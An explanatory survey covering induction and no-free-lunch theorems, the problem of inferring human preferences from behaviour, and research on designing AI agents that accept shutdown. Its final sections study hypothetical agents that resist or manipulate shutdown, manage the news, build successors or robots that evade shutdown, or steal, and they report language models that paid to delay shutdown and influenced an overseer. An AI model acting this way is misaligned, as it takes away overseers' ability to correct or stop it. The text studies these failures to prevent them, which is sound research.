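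That defence is reasonable, but what counts as simple depends on the programming language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point with the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later. In a language where "grue" is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in ours. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the data grow. But for any given dataset and any continuation of it, there is a language that makes that continuation simple. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that the theorems formalize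 Goodman's riddle rather than Hume's argument.

Automating the choice doesn't remove this problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the original theorems lose their force under reasonable assumptions about the functions, but argues that any procedure for judging those assumptions is itself a choice that needs defending. The evidence that data are simple also comes from data already collected. Expecting future data to be simple too means reasoning from the past to the future, so Hume's question about induction remains.

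### Following the most successful predictors

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz aims to show that a certain way of using past success does almost as well as the best method available, without trying to show that induction will succeed (*In Search for Optimal Methods*, 2023). The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who argued that induction is the best we can do even if nothing guarantees success. Reichenbach's argument had a gap, because a clairvoyant might predict better than any scientist. Schurz answers by applying induction to the methods themselves, so that one should follow the clairvoyant if the clairvoyant keeps being right.

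Simply copying whichever method has the best record isn't safe, since rivals could be right until someone copies them and then go wrong. Schurz's preferred method, attractivity-weighted meta-induction, predicts a weighted average of all the available predictions. After n rounds with m methods, a method whose total score is S has a weight proportional to

exp(S · √(8 ln m / (n + 1))).

If two methods have scored 60 and 50 points in 100 rounds, the better one gets about ten times the weight of the other.

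The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, including one designed to mislead. After n rounds with m available methods, meta-induction's average score is below that of the best method by at most 1.77 times the square root of (ln m)/n. With ten methods, this is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than one point after 100,000. Schurz calls the bound tight, which would mean that no method can guarantee a much smaller gap. The guarantee requires predictions that can be averaged, such as probabilities, and a scoring rule under which the loss from averaging two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. For yes-or-no predictions, meta-induction must make random choices or use a group of predictors who divide their votes.

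Schurz then adds that inductive methods have so far been more successful than their rivals, so meta-induction recommends that we keep using them. He argues that this isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction is mathematical and doesn't rely on its past success.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem. If all sequences are equally likely, meta-induction is right half the time in yes-or-no prediction, like every other method. Its advantage appears only in sequence-by-sequence comparisons. Suppose one method's error is 45 points lower than another's on a tenth of all sequences and 5 points higher on the rest. Their average errors are equal, but the first method is never more than 5 points behind, while the second is sometimes 45 points behind. Wolpert says standard Bayesian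 decision theory gives no reason to prefer the first method on these grounds. He notes that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch, so the guarantee has little bearing on how they work.

Schurz replies that equal weights give probability zero to the set of infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. This set is uncountable, and it contains the only sequences in which intelligent prediction can succeed. Meta-induction may do slightly worse in the short run, but it limits losses when events are irregular and does well when they are regular. Preferring it for this reason means caring about the largest possible shortfall as well as the average. That is sensible for someone who has no idea which sequences are likely, though no theorem requires it.

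Wolpert also describes circumstances in which anti-cross-validation beats chance and cross-validation does worse than chance. Schurz agrees that these exist, but points out that the example gives cross-validation no access to anti-cross-validation. If anti-cross-validation is among the available methods and keeps succeeding, meta-induction will eventually follow it.

Of all these workarounds, Schurz's comes closest to answering Hume, because its guarantee doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. It can do without that assumption because the guarantee is weaker. If every available method fails, meta-induction fails too. The guarantee also applies to the average over all rounds so far, not to the next prediction. A method that has led for 1,000 rounds may be wrong from then on, and meta-induction will still follow it for a while before the weights change.

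## Inferring what people want from what they do

Predictions can eventually be checked against what happens, so experience can reveal that a learning method rests on bad assumptions. Learning what a person wants is harder, because nobody ever observes the goal itself. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour, looks for a reward function that would explain it, and then tries to increase that reward. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the person wants it. Researchers like this approach because people find it hard to write down their goals.

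The approach is risky because people don't always choose the best way to reach their goals, and their mistakes have patterns. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that assumed the student was acting optimally would infer that the student likes to lose sleep over deadlines and then miss them.

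In 2015 Christiano isolated the problem by imagining a program with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program could predict the person perfectly, but a perfect imitation would repeat the student's mistake. To do better than the person, the program would have to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which requires a model of human error. Christiano called this model "the main affair" and thought that nobody had made much progress on it.

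### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour alone does not determine what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what to do in every situation. It includes all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

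Suppose Ana can have soup or salad, and takes the soup. Here are three pairs that fit:

| Planner | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | Predicted choice | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Soup | Soup |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Soup | Salad |
| Takes soup, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Soup | Either |

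Almost everyone would choose the first explanation, but all three predict Ana's choice equally well. Watching her for longer doesn't help decide between them. If she takes salad on hot days, the first explanation gives salad a higher reward on those days, the second gives it a lower one, and the third adds "salad when hot" to the planner's list.

The general theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p return π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A helper also has no policy that is safe for every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result of Everitt and colleagues, by which every policy falls short of the best one, for some reward function, by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and any reward function.

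### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, a common way round no-free-lunch theorems, fails here when simplicity is measured by program length. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy in one short step, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The pair with no goal is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is nearly as simple as any pair can be.

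The reversed goal is just as hard to exclude. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the goal leaves the behaviour unchanged. The two descriptions differ in length by only a couple of minus signs. Program length depends on the programming language, but choosing a language that favours the right pair would require already knowing that pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the pair with no goal.

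Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these alternatives. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when someone presents the question differently.

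These are good reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complicated, but they don't show that a much shorter description of the behaviour exists. If people act by planning towards goals, the shortest description might contain the right planner and the right goals. The conjecture is therefore less secure than the theorem. But the argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. A program that pursued the reverse of what people want would be as harmful as possible.

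### Assuming that mistakes are random

The usual workaround is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the expected total reward after taking it. If soup is worth one unit more to Ana than salad, she chooses soup about 73% of the time. This assumption rules out the reversed goal because it implies that people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

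Christiano thinks that such simple models can work for a narrow task like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. This is because people, like the student, tend to underestimate how long work will take. Their errors therefore don't cancel out, and more data can make the program more confident of the wrong goal.

Some ambiguity remains even if the noise model is right. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines the reward only up to a function Φ of the situation. If s is the current situation, s′ the next one, and β the weight on future rewards, then r(s, a) leads to the same behaviour as

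r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The extra terms cancel over time, so a program that pursues either reward in the same environment will do equally well. If the environment changes, the best actions under the two rewards can differ. Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference action in every situation.

Economists also have trouble separating what people want from what they believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine both. But when researchers know the goal in advance, as with a tennis player who wants to win, they can use the player's choices to study the player's beliefs.

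### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases from data instead of having someone specify them. Because of the theorem, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and also assumed either that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

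The demonstrators were simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate the demonstrators' planning, and the researchers then looked for the rewards that best explained the behaviour. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

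| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and goals together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and goals together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the demonstrator was optimal, the program with no starting point predicted 72.4% of the demonstrator's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the program that started from an optimal planner. Yet the program with no starting point had learned almost nothing about goals, and testing its predictions would not have revealed this failure.

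Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network only approximated planning. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support that conclusion for demonstrators without noise, but over all twelve demonstrators the exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones. Better networks would reduce this loss but would still need a starting assumption. Real people are also likely to have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that both learning methods share.

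*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns how behaviour relates to goals from tasks in which the goals are known. The assumption has become easier to check because researchers can choose tasks where the goal is obvious. They still have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when the goal isn't obvious.

### Stating assumptions and asking people

Inferring what people want from what they do requires assumptions about their goals or mistakes that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple one can single out a complicated goal.

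*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic case, developers give a program a few labelled examples, such as a case of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's judgement, and the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. The program works out the general difference between a bias and a preference, and can then learn more from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too mixed up for a few examples to separate. Anchoring looks formally more like a taste than like another bias, hindsight bias. The program would then treat psychology papers as more behaviour to predict, without learning from them which behaviour is a mistake.

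Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem, because an answer is also behaviour. A politician's speech, for example, may be a poor guide to the politician's goals. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often act more impatiently than they think they should, and the difference may reveal a bias. But the program needs some basis for giving approval more weight than action. Martin accepts that the program would still need labels, though perhaps far fewer.

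The process that produces a decision is also evidence of what a person wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. She wants the money if she calls because the cards make her likely to win, and she wants to flatter him if she calls because his confidence suggests that she will lose. Someone could tell which she wants by reading her reasoning, but only if they already knew which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob's confidence and winning.

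### Whether everyday understanding is enough

Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing all of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might even show that there is no definite answer to what a person "really" wants. On this view, the workarounds leave the problem as hard as before, because they depend on a model of human error that is just as difficult to build.

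Others point out that people infer each other's goals all the time. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do so even when someone fails. Their program also infers goals from failed attempts, by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. Stuart Russell argued against the theorem's practical importance with the example of Garry Kasparov, who won a game of chess against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

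Armstrong answers Russell in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. It is ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov wanted to lose, since he was playing in public for $700,000. But Armstrong has tried to lose to his young daughter at chess, and has sometimes won anyway. Context distinguishes the two cases, and using it requires knowing what people care about, including that they value dollars more than Monopoly money.

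Language models have learned from human writing many of the assumptions needed to infer what someone wants. Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a weak move against Deep Blue, and it answered that he definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was Kasparov's daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her. A reader got the same results from a version trained on human feedback, but the original version gave imaginative and unhelpful answers. The assumptions therefore came both from what people wrote and from how they judged the model's answers.

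Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about how hard it is to supply the missing assumptions. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agreed with a critic that extracting people's shared assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but thought both were possible. Language models have made this view much more plausible for familiar situations, where people largely agree about what others want. They help less with decisions that no one has faced before or on which people disagree about what counts as a mistake, because then there is no shared assumption to learn.

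### When extra evidence identifies a bias or a goal

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) states more exactly what has to be assumed. It studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. The user chooses each option with a probability equal to their current belief that it is best. An observer sees only the choices. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user notices only half of the successes. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options succeed 40% and 20% of the time, so the observer cannot tell them apart, however many choices they see.

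Intervention can help if the user has confirmation bias and discounts bad results from an option they already trust. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user stops trusting it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of failures identifies the bias with any required reliability. The observer learns nothing from this test about the user who misses half of the successes, because that user sees every failure correctly.

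The guarantee depends on the observer knowing how each type of user learns and that both types want only success. Someone who liked the option for another reason would also keep choosing it, and the test would count this as bias. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also starts by assuming that we know how a person forms beliefs about an AI system's behaviour, and examines when their feedback reveals their goals. The paper then relaxes the requirement to know this belief model exactly.

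These results partly solve the problem by showing which observations would distinguish particular explanations. But researchers choose the possible explanations in advance, so they assume the part of the answer that, according to the theorem, can't be inferred from behaviour.

### Training language models on human judgements

Developers of language models face the same problem when they fit a reward model to people's choices between responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores, so a nearly even split counts as a small difference in quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may also be evenly divided because an important difference is hard to notice.

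Suppose careful judges would score three responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. Under time pressure, 60% of judgements favour A over B, 60% favour A over C, and 88% favour B over C. Each majority favours the better response. But if the log-odds are treated as differences between scores, those differences are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and no set of scores fits all three, because the difference between A and C should be the sum of the other two. When the comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting scores rank B above A.

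More data doesn't solve this. In Xing's model, the log-odds ℓ for two responses are

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the real difference in quality, β is how much attention people pay to it, and η is a habit such as preferring longer answers. For any Δ and β, one can choose η to fit the data exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's argument again, with habits in place of the planner that ignores its goal. Xing found that votes on the website Chatbot Arena contain cyclic patterns which no single set of scores can reproduce. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could disagreement among the many people who voted.

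Additional measurements can remove some of the ambiguity. Xing suggests measuring response times and eye movements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that estimates both a response's quality and the uncertainty about it. Doubling all the qualities and uncertainties leaves every comparison between responses unchanged, so these comparisons can't determine their values. Judging each response against two fixed standards can determine them if the uncertainty is normally distributed.

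*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead gives less weight to a judgement when the person was probably not thinking rationally. It assumes that a true preference lies behind the biased one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no true preference, because they answer questions they have no opinion on or make up a preference on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority view on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Deciding whose answers to remove requires a normative assumption, since a person can be consistently wrong.

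*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a trained model can still be useful when its reward is only partly determined. How much the ambiguity matters also depends on why developers ask for people's judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who apply the designers' own standards, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators with authority to decide what the system should do. Developers who use annotators' judgements as evidence need to know how annotators make mistakes. If annotators have authority instead, developers may not need to infer a hidden goal, but they do need to justify letting these particular people decide.

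## Designing an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown

Because behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want, an AI system may end up with the wrong goal, and its developers will then need to switch it off. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, since it can usually achieve more that way. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked how to design an agent without this reason. They studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

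1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent this.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Simple programs meet these requirements easily. The difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to disable the button or talk people out of using it. Soares and colleagues didn't want to rely on penalties for such behaviour, because the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of resistance the penalties didn't cover.

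### Utility indifference

The obvious design has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 units, shutting down is worth 2, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 6 on average. If the agent can reduce the chance to 10% by giving up 1 unit of value from normal operation, this is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it will interfere. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 20, the agent will instead try to get the button pressed, because leaving it alone is worth 15, while giving up the same unit to raise the chance to 90% is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9.

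Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the agent indifferent to whether people stop it. Armstrong imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This is little protection if the AI can take control of the detonator or the person. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that has taken action a and is then told to shut down receives the compensation

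f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where U_N is the utility of normal operation, U_S is the utility of shutting down, and E is the expected value. In the first example, an agent that leaves the button alone receives 10 − 2 = 8 units of compensation, so shutting down is worth 10, the same as carrying on. If it interferes, both outcomes are worth 9. The agent therefore won't pay anything to change the chance that someone presses the button.

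Soares and colleagues found that this agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads it to "manage the news". Suppose normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, which raises the expected value of normal operation, given an unpressed button, to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

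Utility indifference also fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machinery, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work because it lowers the value of normal operation, and the compensation cancels any loss from machinery that fails to stop. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about unpressed buttons might solve the coin problem, but that the machinery problem was harder. The fourth requirement conflicts with the fifth unless someone decides how much effort obedient successors are worth.

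A later theorem suggests that adjusting the utilities won't be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single numerical reward. It proves that no such reward can meet all five requirements across a class of environments where the agent can, among other things, overwrite its own reward.

### Thornley's three theorems

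Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves more general results, which don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The first theorem is about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the chance of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem assumes that:

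- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- it judges an action by predicting what it will do or get next (backward induction);
- it doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button;
- it doesn't care about shifts of probability between options that it finds equally good;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better of two options.

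The second theorem also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values them equally, the slightest improvement to one creates a preference. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so in at least 30 it will have a reason to influence the button.

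The third theorem shows that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent prefers earning 3 units today and 3 tomorrow to earning 3 today and then shutting down. If it is patient enough to prefer 2 today and 5 tomorrow to 3 on both days, it also prefers 2 today and 5 tomorrow to earning 3 today and then shutting down. It will therefore give up a unit today to avoid a shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more, but an agent with no patience would be of little use.

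The theorems imply that a safe design has to break at least one of their conditions, but they don't prove that a useful agent must resist shutdown. Thornley sees little hope in breaking most of them. An agent without backward induction, for instance, couldn't think even one step ahead. Developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating the button, but manipulation is a complicated idea, and nobody could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. Utility indifference makes preferences depend on the available options and has the defects already described. Thornley instead gives up completeness.

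Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes would treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and might also dislike ignoring it. The objection is a good reason not to infer from the theorem alone that dangerous agents will resist shutdown. But it doesn't remove the need for a safeguard, since training might produce an agent that doesn't care about people's wishes.

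### Preferences between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory here is a possible life of the agent, and its length depends on when the agent receives the signal to shut down. In the example of the facts, such an agent prefers five facts to four when both lives are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short life and any long one.

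"Preference" here only describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. People can have incomplete preferences too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No way of scoring each flavour with a single number can represent these choices.

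Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between different lengths of time before shutdown need not resist shutdown half the time, because real actions only change the probabilities of those lengths. A competent agent never considers any length impossible, so it has some chance of every length whether it resists shutdown or allows it. It can therefore prefer one of these options instead of choosing between them at random.

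The argument then needs a condition about costly shifts. Suppose a wheel decides which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't pay the shopkeeper to make one flavour more likely. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lengths shouldn't pay to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and has these options:

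| | Shut down early | Shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

Resisting produces 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown produces 1.2, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of its life. Allowing shutdown produces more paperclips in both columns, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is worthless to people. The argument requires that resisting reduces the number of paperclips the agent makes, however long it lives. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because resisting uses time and energy that could have gone into making paperclips.

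Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for a short lifespan and another for a long one. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from a few further assumptions. In the simplest form of Neutrality+, the agent adds up an option's expected utility for each possible lifespan and ignores how likely the lifespans are. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Developers can give the lifespans different weights, so that the agent plans as if early shutdown were unlikely. It then behaves like someone certain that they can't change when they will die.

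### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary training tends to produce agents that make a definite choice. Thornley and colleagues therefore have the agent repeat the same task many times without remembering how long its earlier lives were, and reward it less for repeating a length. On run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how many earlier runs had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the largest total the agent could collect in a life of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and both of the first two runs were short. On the third run, collecting every available coin earns 0.9 in a short life and about 1.11 in a long one. Since the agent can't remember which length it has neglected, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as many coins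 as it can.

After early tests on very simple agents, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train neural networks. The networks moved around small grids, collecting coins and deciding whether to press a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of the choice between lengths, which is 1 when two lengths are equally likely. They measured usefulness by the coins collected as a share of the most possible for the length chosen.

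On new grids, neutral networks trained by two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while networks trained with an ordinary reward scored close to zero. Both sets of neutral networks scored 0.74 for usefulness, 11% and 18% higher than their ordinary counterparts. The ordinary networks had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the neutral ones from learning those grids too closely.

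They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a better and a worse short life, and a better and a worse long one. They then used 500 separate questions to test whether the models would accept a lower score at every length to make a longer life more likely, a choice the models had not practised. As in the paperclip example, this choice raised the average score.

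| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between lengths | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both models also chose the better life of each length almost every time. The results support Thornley's prediction that training on POST makes agents more neutral when outcomes are uncertain. But a neutral agent would never give anything up to delay shutdown, and a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would still do so on about a quarter of the questions. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%.

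It is also unclear what Llama learned. In control questions where delaying shutdown gave a better score at every length, a neutral agent should have chosen to delay. Qwen favoured delaying, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown. That would be closer to the aversion that Thornley considers hard to train reliably than to a lack of preference between lengths.

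### Incomplete preferences over several choices

An agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of acceptable choices and end up worse off. Suppose it has a short life with five facts. It may swap this for a long life with three facts, because it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a short life with four facts. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it prefers the life it started with. The agent might complete its preferences to avoid such losses, and then start resisting shutdown.

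Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan that avoids the loss and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes the agent's present choices depend on what it gave up in the past. Thornley answers that being irrational in this way doesn't matter if developers can train agents to do it. Also, once the agent is in use, every option should carry some chance of every length, and Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences between such options.

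However, a neutral agent violates another standard condition, independence, which requires that a preference between X and Y stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that a certain kind of incompleteness conflicts with independence and negative dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Thornley uses negative dominance to extend POST from trajectories to gambles, and accepts the loss of independence. Giving up completeness therefore leads to another impossibility result, but this one does not force the agent to resist shutdown.

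Without independence, the problem of managing the news returns. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent will earn $2 however a coin toss turns out, but the toss determines whether it could earn more later. If it does nothing, its expected total in a long life is $2.50. It could instead build a robot that will resist shutdown only when there is an extra $3 to earn. This raises its expected total in a long life to about $3.33 and doesn't change its expected total in a short life, so a neutral agent builds the robot. It wouldn't if building the robot cost $1. Thornley expects such commitments usually to cost too much, and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to notice. This is probably true of an agent that has to build a robot, but it is less clearly true of software that can make a commitment with a few lines of code.

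### Copies and successors

POST doesn't guarantee that an agent's successors will allow shutdown. A reply to a reader in a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that an agent would create other agents if this looked useful enough at every possible trajectory length. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral and are much easier to make than capable agents with different preferences. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend resources on hiding what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

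This makes harmful successors less likely, but doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement. Like the tiling results, it gives some reason to expect an agent to keep its own design. But the agent could still hire or build a different system because it was cheaper, and POST wouldn't make it check whether that system allowed shutdown.

### The price in usefulness

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would be better off with the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent trained on POST does so only half the time. The loss has no upper limit, because any number of coins can be added that only a longer game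 can reach. The usefulness score in the experiments doesn't count this loss, because it compares each game only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly, but only a 1% chance if it steals. The average total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but a neutral agent steals because theft pays $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, so they don't have to get its other goals right the first time. That works for mistakes people can notice and undo.

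Some of the lost usefulness is unavoidable, because the proposal is meant to prevent agents that would make sacrifices to keep working. But a neutral agent can protect itself from accidents, because only the shutdown signal determines the length of its life. A rubbish-collecting robot would wait for traffic to pass before crossing a road, since being hit by a car would reduce the work it did in a life of the same length.

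### Giving up a different condition

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the goal an agent learns instead of making its preferences incomplete. As Cullen and colleagues describe it, the trained agent acts as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes. It has no reason to give anything up to prevent a request it expects to be able to ignore. In Thornley's terms, the method gives up backward induction, because the agent judges its actions by a deliberately false prediction about its next step. Thornley dismissed this option too quickly, since an agent can ignore the real effect of a shutdown request and still plan ahead in every other respect.

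*Corrigibility Transformation* reports that its method meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements of Soares and colleagues, and that an extension addresses the fourth. It also criticises Thornley's proposal for reducing performance and for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. The second criticism follows from the agent ignoring how likely each run length is. Developers can give long runs less weight, but the weights can't change when a command makes a long run much less likely. The transformed goal has the advantage of covering successors, but developers can train and measure POST simply by recording when each run ends.

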